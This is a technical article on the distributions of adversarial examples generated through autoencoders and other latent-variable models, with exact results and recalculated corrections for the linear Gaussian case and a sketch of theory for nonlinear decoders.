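# Distributions of adversarial examples generated by probabilistic autoencoders and other latent-variable models

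## Generative models as a source of adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered or generated so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person would still give it the original label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints a well-known case, a photograph of a panda with a faint computed pattern added to its pixels. People still see a panda, but the network, which had labelled the clean photograph correctly, now outputs "gibbon" with high confidence. Pure static that a network labels confidently is not an adversarial example under this definition, because static has no right label, though the confident label is still a flaw in the network.

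Most attacks edit pixels directly and keep the edit small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as a maximisation: over all perturbations δ in an allowed set S, find the one with the highest loss L(θ, x + δ, y). The loss is the number that training pushes down, so a high loss means a bad prediction. θ stands for the classifier's weights and y for the correct label. S is usually a ball in some norm. With the ℓ∞ norm, for instance, no single pixel may change by more than a radius ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the ball in small steps:

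xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The attack moves each pixel by α in that direction, and the projection Π brings the image back into the ball if the step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered closely, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

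An attacker can also use a generative model to turn an image into a short code, change the code, and turn it back into an image. The pixels may change a great deal, but in ways the model learned from real data, such as a thicker pen stroke or a narrower building.

### Codes, encoders and decoders

A latent-variable model generates data in two steps. It draws a short hidden vector z, the code, from a fixed distribution called the prior, which is usually a standard normal. A decoder then maps the code to an input x. Strictly, the decoder gives a distribution p(x|z), for example a picture plus independent Gaussian noise at every pixel. Averaging over all codes gives the model's distribution of data:

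p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

The codes can be very short. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) used 20 latent variables for MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

Going the other way, from an input to the codes that could have produced it, means finding the posterior p(z|x). For a neural decoder nobody can usually compute this exactly. The variational autoencoder (VAE) gets around the difficulty with a second network, the encoder, which outputs an approximate posterior q(z|x): a normal distribution with a mean μ(x) and a separate variance for each coordinate of the code. Training raises a lower bound on log p(x):

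E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The expectation is high when codes drawn from q decode to something close to x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another, and subtracting it keeps the codes for each input near the prior.

A user of a trained VAE can choose between mean coding and sampled coding. Mean coding takes the most probable code, μ(x), and the most probable output for that code. Sampled coding draws the code and the output at random from the model's distributions. The two methods produce different distributions of images even without an attacker. If the decoder is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the VAE becomes probabilistic PCA, which has exact formulas for those distributions.

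The same description applies to other generators with some changes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real data. Creswell and Bharath (2018) point out in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* that a GAN comes with no map from data back to codes. A normalizing flow is an invertible function, so every input has exactly one code, and its likelihood can be computed exactly, as Lu (2026) notes in a textbook on generative models. A diffusion model adds noise to data over many steps and learns to reverse the process.

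### Attacks on an autoencoder and attacks through one

An autoencoder is any encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input, and it can itself be attacked. Tabacof and colleagues searched for a small pixel distortion that would make an original image's code match the code of an unrelated target image. If the search succeeds, the autoencoder outputs the target when given a picture that looks like the original. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, described a practical scenario in which two people save bandwidth by sending each other VAE codes instead of images. An attacker puts a doctored kitten picture on a web page, the sender encodes and shares it, and the receiver's decoder produces, for example, a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

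Two groups disagree on how easy it is to attack autoencoders. Tabacof and colleagues found them much more resistant than classifiers, and strengthening the attack required a roughly proportional increase in visible distortion. When they targeted the output image directly, they only managed to blur it. Kos and colleagues tried what seems to be the same direct attack and found it very successful.

Neither result says much about the subject here, which is attacks *through* an autoencoder. In those the generator works as designed and a separate classifier fails. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, state the attacker's problem in a form that mirrors the pixel version. With encoder enc, decoder dec and classifier f, find the latent shift Δz that solves

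max L( f(dec(enc(x) + Δz)), y )  subject to ‖Δz‖ ≤ ε

The attacker can solve this with latent PGD, which applies the same PGD steps as before to the code. This works because gradients pass from the classifier back through the decoder. The terminology in the literature can be misleading. The "latent attack" of Kos and colleagues edits pixels to steer the code, while *LatentPoison* edits the code itself. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) treats *LatentPoison* as the start of latent-space attacks on classifiers.

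Current work still uses the basic method. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) takes the pretrained VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion, keeps its weights fixed, and optimises an image's latent code against a surrogate classifier. The aim is for the decoded image to fool other classifiers too.

### Three ways to use the generator

The formula above moves the code of a given input. A VAE's encoder supplies this starting code, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) trains a separate "inverter" network to produce it. The paper's search method needs no gradients. It samples 5,000 codes within a small distance of the starting code, decodes them, and queries the classifier. If no prediction changes, it widens the distance by 0.01 and tries again. Among the codes that change the prediction, it keeps the one closest to the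 starting code.

An attacker can also create an adversarial input without starting from an existing one. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, sample a code z⁰ from the prior, choose a class for the generator to produce, and then adjust the code until the classifier reports a different class. Their loss has one term that raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, one that penalises codes far from z⁰, and one that favours images that a second classifier, trained with the GAN, assigns to the intended class. The distance penalty makes the results vary with the random starting code. Without it, they explain, the search might always end at the same image for a given class. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes a related search over the codes of a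 conditional GAN (one that takes a class label as an extra input), using evolutionary computation instead of gradients.

The remaining option is to train a network whose outputs are already adversarial. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) trains a feed-forward network to change an image slightly so that the target classifier assigns it a chosen wrong class. All the optimisation happens during training, so generating each new adversarial input takes one pass through the network. This method does not require a latent code to shift or a latent radius, and its output distribution is the result of passing the data through the network.

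### The base distribution and the shift

An attacker who runs any of these procedures many times gets a whole distribution of inputs, and for the two that shift a code it helps to write each adversarial input as a sum:

x_adv = dec(z) + [ dec(z + Δz) − dec(z) ]

The term dec(z) is the generator's output without an attack, and its distribution is the base distribution D′. The bracketed term is the effect of the latent shift Δz. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses this split for the linear model, where the bracketed term is a fixed matrix times Δz.

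D′ generally differs from the real data distribution D. VAE reconstructions tend to be blurry, for example, and a classifier may do worse on blurry images whether or not anyone has touched the codes. Xiao and colleagues accordingly divide the excess risk (the rise in expected loss when adversarial inputs replace clean ones) into two parts:

excess risk = [ loss on attacked D′ − loss on D′ ] + [ loss on D′ − loss on D ]

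They label the left bracket "perturbation" and the right one "change of distribution". The identity holds for any generator, so an experiment that compares accuracy on clean test images with accuracy under a latent attack measures the sum of both brackets. Separating them requires a control run that passes images through the generator with Δz = 0.

The attacker's distribution D′ depends on the sampling procedure. Xiao and colleagues consider encoding real data with mean coding, encoding it with sampled coding, and drawing codes from the prior without any real input. In their linear model, all three give Gaussians with the same mean, but the covariances differ unless the data lie exactly in a subspace with the same dimension as the code.

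The attacker picks Δz after seeing z, so the shift depends on the input and the final distribution is not simply D′ plus independent noise. The stopping rule also affects the distribution. Stutz and colleagues stop as soon as the predicted label changes, and Zhao and colleagues keep the nearest successful example, so their examples should cluster just past the classifier's decision boundary. An attack that keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps should produce examples farther past the boundary. Two papers can therefore use the same generator and radius but sample rather different distributions.

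### What "noise level" can mean

Papers in this area use "noise" for several quantities that have little to do with one another.

| Quantity | What it is | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder noise σ² | Variance of p(x\|z): whatever in the input the code does not explain | The model's designer, or training |
| Encoder spread | Variance of q(z\|x): uncertainty about which code belongs to an input | The encoder, separately for each input |
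| Latent radius ε | Largest size allowed for the latent shift Δz | The attacker |
| Diffusion noise | Noise that a diffusion model adds to the data at each step | The model's noise schedule, and the step at which a user stops |

The attacker chooses the latent shift deliberately, so its radius is not noise. Decoder noise and encoder spread are easier to confuse because they are related. In the linear model, the encoder's covariance is σ² times another matrix, so decoder noise and encoder spread vanish together, but they are in different spaces and take different values. Mean coding removes the random grain from the output, but σ² still matters because it sets how heavily reconstruction error counts against the KL term during training.

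Latent radii are also hard to compare with pixel radii. Stutz and colleagues use 0.3 for both, but in pixel space that is nearly a third of the way from black to white, while in their latent space it is a modest step in a ten-dimensional code whose coordinates run from −2 to 2. Xiao and colleagues train against pixel attacks of radius 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the larger ones of ImageNet. They pair these with latent radii of 1, 0.1 and 0.02, which they chose by looking at the quality of the generated images. A unit step in the code can change the image by different amounts depending on the decoder and on the starting code, so a latent radius can only be interpreted together with its model.

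### On the manifold, off the manifold, and the true label

Real images take up a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Researchers commonly assume that they lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. A change to an image is on-manifold if it moves along this surface and off-manifold if it moves away from it. In a set of handwritten characters, for example, some background pixels are black in every image, so an attack that brightens one of them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues studied pixel attacks on a synthetic set of letters whose manifold they knew by construction. When they projected the adversarial examples back onto the manifold, the result was almost always the original image, which suggests that the attacks leave the manifold nearly at a right angle.

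Decoded images lie on the surface that the decoder traces out as its code varies, so researchers call latent attacks on-manifold. Xiao and colleagues add the word "approximate", which is more accurate because the decoder's surface is only an estimate of the true data manifold. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Stutz and colleagues report that the quality of their generator clearly limited the quality of the examples. A code far out in the tail of the prior also decodes to a point on the surface, but in a region where the generator saw little or no training data, so Stutz and colleagues clip the codes to a fixed range. Sampling random decoder noise pushes the image off the surface, as does an attack variant by Song and colleagues that adds a small optimised pixel pattern to the generator's output.

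An attack that stays on the surface can change the true label. Pixel attacks mostly avoid this problem, because the attacker can assume that the label stays the same if no pixel changes much. The surface for one class runs close to the surface for another, so if an attacker shifts the latent code of a handwritten 5 far enough, the decoder produces a 6, and a classifier that labels it "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that an on-manifold adversarial example x̃ satisfy f(x̃) ≠ y while y remains the most probable label under the true data distribution, so that p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′.

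Nobody knows those true probabilities for real images, and not every paper imposes the condition. Zhao and colleagues require only that the prediction change, which allows the content of the image to change too. In some of their results on photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and, in one case, turning a tree into a tower. A person looking at that last picture might well agree that it shows a tower.

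The usual safeguard is to tie the generator to the class. Stutz and colleagues train a separate VAE-GAN (a VAE with a GAN's discriminator added) for each class, and Xiao and colleagues use generators that take the label as an input. A small radius also helps, but neither measure is a guarantee. Song and colleagues, whose generator also takes the label as an input, showed each generated digit to five crowd workers and took the majority vote, which recovered the right label for 99.6% of genuine MNIST digits. For adversarial images made against two classifiers with certified defences (defences with a proof covering small pixel changes), the majority vote matched the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of cases. The shares were about 96% for eights but only 48.3% and 57.3% for ones.

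The search probably yields images that don't match their intended labels more often than the generator's ordinary error rate would suggest. It selects codes for which the classifier's output differs from the intended label, and a malformed "1" that looks like a 7 easily meets that criterion. An automatic count would include that image as a successful attack, even though the classifier had classified it correctly.

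## Exact results for the linear Gaussian autoencoder

When the decoder is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the distribution of adversarial inputs has an exact formula. Xiao and colleagues derived it in a 2022 preprint and published the paper in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025. Two steps in the preprint's account of excess risk do not follow from its definitions, though the journal version may differ on both.

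### The data and the model

Xiao and colleagues start with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and opposite means, so x ~ N(yμ, Σ). They flip the sign of every input from the −1 class, which lays the two classes on top of each other, and then treat the whole dataset as one Gaussian, D = N(μ, Σ). Their loss is the negative log-likelihood of an input with d coordinates:

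ℓ(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + ½ log|Σ| + (d/2) log 2π

An input has a high loss if it lies many standard deviations from its own class mean. The predicted class of a new input is the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The covariance is easier to handle in the right coordinates. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. Probabilistic PCA with a code of length q keeps the q directions with the largest variance and treats everything else as noise. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, proved that the likelihood is highest when

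W = U_q (Λ_q − σ²I)^½ R  and  σ² = (λ_{q+1} + … + λ_d) / (d − q)

U_q holds the top q eigenvectors, Λ_q holds their eigenvalues on its diagonal, and R is any rotation of the code. The decoder noise is the mean of the discarded eigenvalues. The rotation has no effect on D′ or on an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the latent shift, so R = I is the simplest choice. The rotation would matter if the attack limited each code coordinate separately, because it would change which shifts are allowed.

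The same solution describes a linear VAE. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied one whose encoder gives every input the same diagonal covariance. They proved that the best value of its training objective equals the best P-PCA likelihood, and that the objective adds no local maxima. The optimum stays the same if a neural network replaces the linear encoder, provided the decoder remains linear. Real training can fall slightly short of this optimum. On 1,000 MNIST images, a linear VAE trained with random estimates of the objective, the usual method for VAEs, reached 939.3, compared with 950.7 with exact gradients. The formulas describe a perfectly trained model with enough data to learn μ and Σ exactly.

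### What encoding and decoding do to the variance

The directions do not interact, so it is enough to follow one of them. Let v be an input's deviation from the mean along a kept direction with variance λ. The most probable value of the matching code coordinate is v√(λ − σ²)/λ. The decoder multiplies this by √(λ − σ²), and the deviation comes out as

v (1 − σ²/λ)

Mean coding therefore shrinks every input towards the class mean, most strongly in the directions where the data vary least. The prior causes this shrinkage by favouring codes near zero. Tipping and Bishop pointed out that the shrinkage makes the reconstruction suboptimal in squared error, and gave a rescaling of the code that undoes it. The code contains no information about deviations in the discarded directions.

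Squaring the shrinkage factor and multiplying by λ gives the variance under mean coding, (λ − σ²)²/λ. A sampled encoder adds noise of variance σ²/λ to the code, which the decoder turns into (λ − σ²)σ²/λ in the output. The sum simplifies:

(λ − σ²)²/λ + (λ − σ²)σ²/λ = λ − σ²

Sampling from the decoder adds another σ² of variance in every direction, kept or discarded. When the encoder and decoder are both sampled, the variance in a kept direction is exactly its original value, λ.

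For sampled coding of real inputs, Xiao and colleagues print the covariance in the kept directions as

(Λ_q − σ²I)² Λ_q⁻¹ + (Λ_q − σ²I) Λ_q⁻¹ σ² + σ²I

and list it separately from the covariance for codes drawn from the prior (again with a sampled decoder), which is just Λ_q. By the algebra above, the long expression also equals Λ_q. Both strategies leave variance σ² in the discarded directions, so they produce the same D′. This simplification is a recalculation and does not appear in the preprint.

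They agree because sampled codes of real inputs, taken together, are distributed like draws from the prior. In each coordinate, a mean code has variance (λ − σ²)/λ and the encoder noise adds σ²/λ, for a total of 1. Somebody who saw only the outputs therefore could not tell which strategy the attacker had used. With sampled coding, however, each output has correlation 1 − σ²/λ with its input in a kept direction, while an output from a random prior code has no corresponding input.

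Under sampled coding, D′ equals D if and only if the discarded eigenvalues are all equal, even if the data do not lie exactly in a q-dimensional subspace, because the mean of those eigenvalues is then correct for each of them. Tipping and Bishop describe this as the case where the covariance model is exact, and add that the assumption is rarely justified in practice. Under mean coding, D′ equals D only if σ² = 0.

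### A four-dimensional example

Suppose the data have four directions with variances 4, 1.25, 1 and 1, and the code has length 2. The decoder noise is then σ² = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The decoder multiplies the first code coordinate by √3, or about 1.73, and the second by 0.5. The numbers in this example are calculated from the formulas rather than taken from the preprint. Two of the four codings are mixtures that the preprint does not consider.

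| Encoder | Decoder | Variance formula, kept directions | First direction (clean 4) | Second direction (clean 1.25) | Each discarded direction (clean 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | (λ − σ²)²/λ | 2.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sampled | Mean | λ − σ² | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean | Sampled | (λ − σ²)²/λ + σ² | 3.25 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Sampled | Sampled | λ | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |

With mean coding, an input that deviates by 1 along the second direction comes back deviating by only 0.2, even though the model nominally keeps that direction. The direction's variance is only slightly above the noise level, so the encoder treats most of any deviation as noise. Even before the attacker shifts anything, the choice of coding changes the spread of the outputs in this direction by a factor of 25.

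The decoder's mean, which is its most probable output, lies in a two-dimensional plane whichever encoder the attacker uses. A clean input has noise in all four directions, so it almost surely lies off that plane. Anyone who knew the plane could identify mean-decoded outputs by checking whether they lie in it. If the encoder and decoder are both sampled, D′ is the clean distribution, so no test can distinguish the outputs from clean inputs.

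Shortening the code to one coordinate raises the noise to σ² = (1.25 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.083. Mean coding now gives a variance of 2.13 in the first direction and zero in the others. Sampled coding still gives 4 in the first direction, but it gives 1.083 in each of the other three, whose true variances are 1.25, 1 and 1. The total variance of 7.25 is correct, but its distribution across directions is slightly wrong. The attacker can also no longer move inputs along the second direction, because no code coordinate controls it.

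Lengthening the code to three coordinates has no effect here. The only discarded eigenvalue is 1, so σ² stays at 1, and the third column of W has length √(1 − 1) = 0. The attacker can therefore change the third code coordinate by any amount without affecting the output. On data whose eigenvalues keep falling, a longer code would lower the noise, reduce the shrinkage and let the attacker move the output in new directions.

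### How high decoder noise switches off parts of the code

Designers often choose σ² instead of fitting it to the data. Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix it at 1. The formula for W then has the same form, but W can only include directions in which the data's variance exceeds σ².

Lucas and colleagues show that moving a zero column of W slightly towards a data direction with variance λ raises the likelihood if λ > σ² and lowers it if λ < σ². When λ < σ², training pushes the column back to zero because the noise term already predicts more variation in that direction than the data contain. The encoder then outputs the prior for the corresponding coordinate of the code regardless of the input, and the decoder ignores that coordinate, which researchers call posterior collapse.

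In the four-dimensional example, fixing σ² at 1.5 switches off the second code coordinate. Mean coding then gives a variance of 1.56 in the first direction and zero elsewhere, while sampled coding gives 4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which is too large in every direction except the first. At σ² = 4 or above, both coordinates are off, so every input decodes to the class mean and the attacker has no control. With σ² = 0.1, mean coding preserves most of the variance in the kept directions (3.80 and 1.06), but sampled outputs have only a tenth of the correct variance in the discarded ones.

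In the linear model, learning σ² along with the weights solves the problem, because lowering the noise raises the likelihood and the bad solutions are no longer stable. Lucas and colleagues tested how far this carries over to deep VAEs by training them with 200 code coordinates on MNIST and 500 on CelebA. They counted a coordinate as collapsed if the encoder's distribution for it stayed within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the prior on at least 99% of inputs. The figures are averages over five runs.

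| σ² (fixed value, or starting value if learned) | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, learned | CelebA, fixed | CelebA, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 73.8% | 80.6% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 27.4% | 47.9% | 2.5% | 54.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 32.7% | 28.8% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27.0% | 0% | 0% |

The general trend matches the linear theory, except in the CelebA runs with fixed noise, where collapse was far more common at a noise value of 0.1 than at 1. The results for learned noise fit the theory less well. On MNIST, the learned σ² always ended between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed coordinates ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the initial value of σ². The final noise level of a deep VAE therefore does not determine how many coordinates have collapsed, and anyone studying a latent attack would have to measure that directly. Lucas and colleagues also applied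 a nonlinear transformation to the images, so the noise values are not on the ordinary pixel scale.

Collapse affects random search around a starting code more than it affects gradient-based attacks. A gradient-based attack barely moves along dead coordinates, since the gradient there is close to zero. With random search, if 90% of 200 coordinates are dead, on average only a tenth of a step's squared length lies in the 20 live ones, so the effective radius is about a third of the nominal one.

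Some papers never mention σ² because they use a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a weight β. Lucas and colleagues point out that, for any β, some choice of σ² and learning rate produces identical weight updates. A high β therefore has the same effect on the code as high decoder noise.

### The optimal latent shift

Xiao and colleagues write each adversarial input as x_adv = x′ + WΔz, with x′ drawn from D′, and look for the shift that raises the loss most. In place of a hard limit on its length they charge a price, L/2 times the squared length. In one kept direction, where v′ is the deviation of x′ from the mean, the attacker maximises

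½ (v′ + √(λ − σ²) Δz)² / λ − ½ L Δz²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δz = v′ √(λ − σ²) / ((L − 1)λ + σ²)

which is one coordinate of their general formula, Δz = Wᵀ(LΣ − WWᵀ)⁻¹(x′ − μ). The price has to exceed 1 − σ²/λ in every kept direction, or the attacker would gain without limit by moving further.

The optimal shift is proportional to the deviation that is already there. After decoding, it multiplies v′ by

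1 + (λ − σ²) / ((L − 1)λ + σ²)

Multiplying a Gaussian deviation by a constant leaves it Gaussian, so the adversarial inputs follow a Gaussian with the same mean as the clean data and a different covariance. In the example with L = 10, the constant is 1 + 3/37 ≈ 1.081 in the first direction and about 1.020 in the second, so the variances grow by factors of 1.169 and 1.041. The first variance rises from 4 to 4.67 under sampled coding and from 2.25 to 2.63 under mean coding. Since the clean variance is 4, the adversarial inputs under mean coding are still much less spread out than the clean data.

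The radius that corresponds to a given penalty L depends on the coding. At L = 10, the root-mean-square length of the shift is about 0.104 under sampled coding but 0.071 under mean coding, because mean coding leaves smaller deviations to amplify. If the mean-coding attacker lowers the penalty to about 7.04 so that the lengths match, the first variance reaches 2.82, and the comparison with the clean data has the same outcome.

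In the example, the encoder's standard deviation is 0.5 for the first code coordinate and 0.89 for the second, so an attack of length 0.1 moves the code much less than ordinary sampling does. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the encoder's variance was very small, and even slight changes to the code blurred the image.

The formula for sampled coding also requires the attacker to know the decoder's random noise in advance, because the shift depends on x′, which includes that noise. In the procedure, however, the attacker has to shift the code before the decoder draws the noise. An attacker who can see only the code can amplify only the code's share of the variance. By recalculation, the variance in the first direction is then 1.169 × 3 + 1 ≈ 4.51 rather than 4.67.

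A hard radius also changes the shape of the distribution. The formulas hold L constant across inputs, which amounts to fixing the *average* squared length of the shift. If every shift must stay within the same radius ε, an input close to the mean can move as far as one in the tail. For the one-coordinate code in the example with mean coding, the best shift always has length ε and points away from the mean. With ε = 0.1, the decoder turns this into a move of 0.17, so the attack splits the Gaussian at its centre and leaves an empty band 0.34 wide. The tails look almost normal, so a test that checks only for unusually distant inputs would miss the gap.

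### Excess risk and two corrections

Xiao and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 gives the excess risk of the latent attack. With λ′ for the variances of D′, the printed formula is

½ Σ_{i≤q} [ (1 + (λᵢ − σ²)/((L − 1)λᵢ + σ²))² − 1 ] λ′ᵢ/λᵢ + ½ log(Πλ′ᵢ / Πλᵢ) + ½ (Σλ′ᵢ/λᵢ − d)

The sum over kept directions is the effect of the shift, and the remaining terms are the effect of replacing D with D′.

The logarithm should not be there. The theorem evaluates both losses at the same fixed parameters, so the term ½ log|Σ| in the loss is the same number for clean and for adversarial inputs, and it cancels. The proof replaces it with the log-determinant of the covariance of D′ on one side only. Under mean coding this makes the printed formula useless whenever the code discards any variance: λ′ is zero in the discarded directions, the logarithm is minus infinity, and so is the excess risk. Without the logarithm,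 the formula gives these recalculated values for the example at L = 10:

| Encoder | Decoder | Change of distribution | Effect of the shift | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | −1.699 | 0.048 | −1.650 |
| Sampled | Mean | −1.525 | 0.067 | −1.458 |
| Mean | Sampled | −0.174 | 0.086 | −0.088 |
| Sampled | Sampled | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Only the fully sampled attack raises the risk above its value on clean data, and its excess risk falls to 0.067 if the attacker cannot see the decoder noise in advance. In the other three cases, the generator pulls inputs towards the class mean, which lowers their loss by more than the shift raises it. Under mean coding, the attack needs a root-mean-square shift of about 1.43 to match the risk on clean data, which is larger than the codes' own root-mean-square length of 0.97.

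Without a control run at Δz = 0, an experimenter would conclude that such an attack helps the defender. On real images the bias may well go the other way, because points close to the mean always score well under a Gaussian likelihood but not necessarily under a neural classifier.

The other correction concerns how fast the risk grows. If the data lie exactly in a q-dimensional subspace, then σ² = 0, D′ equals D, and the excess risk reduces to

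(q/2) [ (1 + 1/(L − 1))² − 1 ]

with the loss measured inside the subspace. The preprint states that this is of order q/L². But expanding the square gives 2/(L − 1) + 1/(L − 1)², and for large L the first of these terms dominates. The bracket is 0.235 at L = 10, 0.0203 at L = 100 and 0.0020 at L = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the price cuts it roughly tenfold and not a hundredfold, so the correct order is q/L.

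The difference matters once the price is turned into a radius. The optimal shift is now z/(L − 1), and its mean squared length is q/(L − 1)². Setting this equal to ε² gives L = 1 + √q/ε, and substituting that into the excess risk gives

ε√q + ε²/2

This is also a recalculation. For a small radius ε, the risk grows in proportion to ε and to the square root of the number of latent dimensions, q. With ε = 0.1, the risk is 0.105 for q = 1 and 1.005 for q = 100. Under the printed rate, q/L² would be close to ε² for any q, so the number of dimensions would hardly matter. A hard radius gives almost the same answer. The attacker then moves every code outwards by ε, and the mean length of a q-dimensional standard normal vector replaces √q. For q = 2, the mean length is 1.25 and √q is 1.41, but the two are very close when q is large.

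### Attacks in latent space and in input space favour different directions

Theorem 5.2 covers an attack that moves the input along the top q eigenvectors, x_adv = x + U_qΔz, without encoding or decoding. The optimal shift multiplies each deviation by Lλ/(Lλ − 1). This factor is largest where λ is smallest, whereas the latent attack amplifies the high-variance directions most. If an input-space attacker can use all four directions in the example and L = 10, the variances grow by factors of 1.05, 1.18, 1.23 and 1.23, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The latent attack increased the variances by factors of 1.17 and 1.04 in the two kept directions and could not change the variances in the other two.

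The decoder causes the reversal. Moving the code by one unit moves the input by √(λ − σ²), so a perturbation of fixed latent radius moves the input farther along a high-variance direction than along a low-variance one. A perturbation of fixed radius in input space moves the input equally far in every direction, and a small move along a direction where the data hardly vary is enough to produce an unlikely input. If the data have no variance in some direction, any move along it yields an input with zero density, and the excess risk is infinite.

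Xiao and colleagues infer from this that ordinary attacks concentrate on off-manifold directions and tend to overlook on-manifold ones. The preprint's upper bound O(q(λ_q L)⁻²) and lower bound Ω((λ_q L)⁻²) for the input-space attack have the same error in the power of L. The lower bound is still true but too weak, while the upper bound fails for large L and should be O(q/(λ_q L)). Correcting them does not affect the inference, which depends only on the directions with small eigenvalues being the vulnerable ones. Xiao and colleagues also plotted the average direction of latent attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using conditional VAEs with neural decoders, and found it concentrated on the top eigenvectors, as the linear model predicts. The paper's remaining theorems describe what a model would learn if trained on each kind of attacked data.

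### Unlikely inputs and misclassified inputs

"Adversarial" has an unusual meaning in these theorems. The attack makes an input less likely under its own class, without using the classifier. Since the shift amplifies the input's existing deviation, it pushes roughly half the inputs away from the other class, which makes them less typical of their own class but easier to classify.

If the class mean in the example is four units from the origin along the first direction, the classifier depends only on the sign of the first coordinate and misclassifies 2.3% of clean inputs. Sampled coding with L = 10 raises the error to 3.2%. Under mean coding, the attack's shift raises the error on D′ from 0.4% to 0.7%, which is still far below the error on clean inputs.

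An attacker who wanted misclassification would choose a different shift. The classifier's score is linear in the code, so with a hard radius the best shift for the +1 class is the same for every input:

Δz = −ε WᵀΣ⁻¹μ / ‖WᵀΣ⁻¹μ‖

This moves the whole distribution towards the other class (by 0.17 in the example if ε = 0.1) without changing its covariance. The likelihood attack stretches the covariance and does not change the mean, so a detector that checked only the spread of the inputs would detect only the likelihood attack.

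Even the inputs that this second attack pushes across the boundary are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x is the best possible classifier, and the model assumes that training has found it exactly. An input that crosses the boundary is therefore more likely to belong to the other class, so it fails the condition of Stutz and colleagues that the original label must remain the most probable one. An on-manifold input can meet that condition and still be misclassified only if the classifier has learned something wrong about the data, which the linear theory excludes by assumption.

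## Theory for nonlinear generators

In the linear model, a latent shift Δz changes the input by WΔz regardless of the starting code. A neural decoder is nonlinear, so the same shift might thicken a stroke at one code and tilt the digit at another. The linear model's formulas are therefore no longer exact, but they hold approximately near any single code.

### The decoder near a single code

If the decoder G is smooth, a small shift acts almost linearly:

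G(z + Δz) ≈ G(z) + JΔz

J is the decoder's Jacobian at z. It has a row for each pixel and a column for each code coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes with that coordinate. J takes the place of W, but it depends on z.

Suppose h is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀh, so the best small shift of length ε is εJᵀh/‖Jᵀh‖. The decoder turns this into an image change of

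ε JJᵀh / ‖Jᵀh‖

A pixel attack of the same Euclidean length would change the image by εh/‖h‖. Multiplying by JJᵀ removes the part of h that points off the decoder's surface and magnifies the directions in which the output varies most. Xiao and colleagues found the same bias toward high-variance directions in the linear model, but with a curved decoder these directions depend on the image.

The attack also changes how densely the codes are packed. If it moves each code z to z + Δz(z), and no two codes land in the same place, the density at the new location is

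p(z) / |det(I + ∂Δz/∂z)|

The determinant is below 1 where neighbouring codes converge, which happens around a peak of the loss. If the code has one coordinate and the loss has second derivative −2 near a peak, a gradient step of 0.1 shrinks the gaps between codes there by 20% and so raises their density by 25%. The decoder then maps each small Gaussian cloud of codes, with covariance S, to a roughly Gaussian cloud of images with covariance JSJᵀ (plus σ²I if the attacker samples the decoder noise). The full distribution is a mixture of many such clouds, each with its own orientation, and usually has no closed-form expression.

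The approximation gets worse quickly as the shift grows. For example, the decoder G(z) = (cos z, sin z) wraps a single number around a circle. Starting from z = 0, a shift of 0.1 puts the linear prediction 0.005 away from the true output. A shift of 1 puts it at (1, 1), which is well off the circle and 0.49 away from the true output, so a shift ten times larger gives an error almost a hundred times larger. Latent PGD limits this error by recomputing the gradient after every step, so J only needs to be accurate over a short distance.

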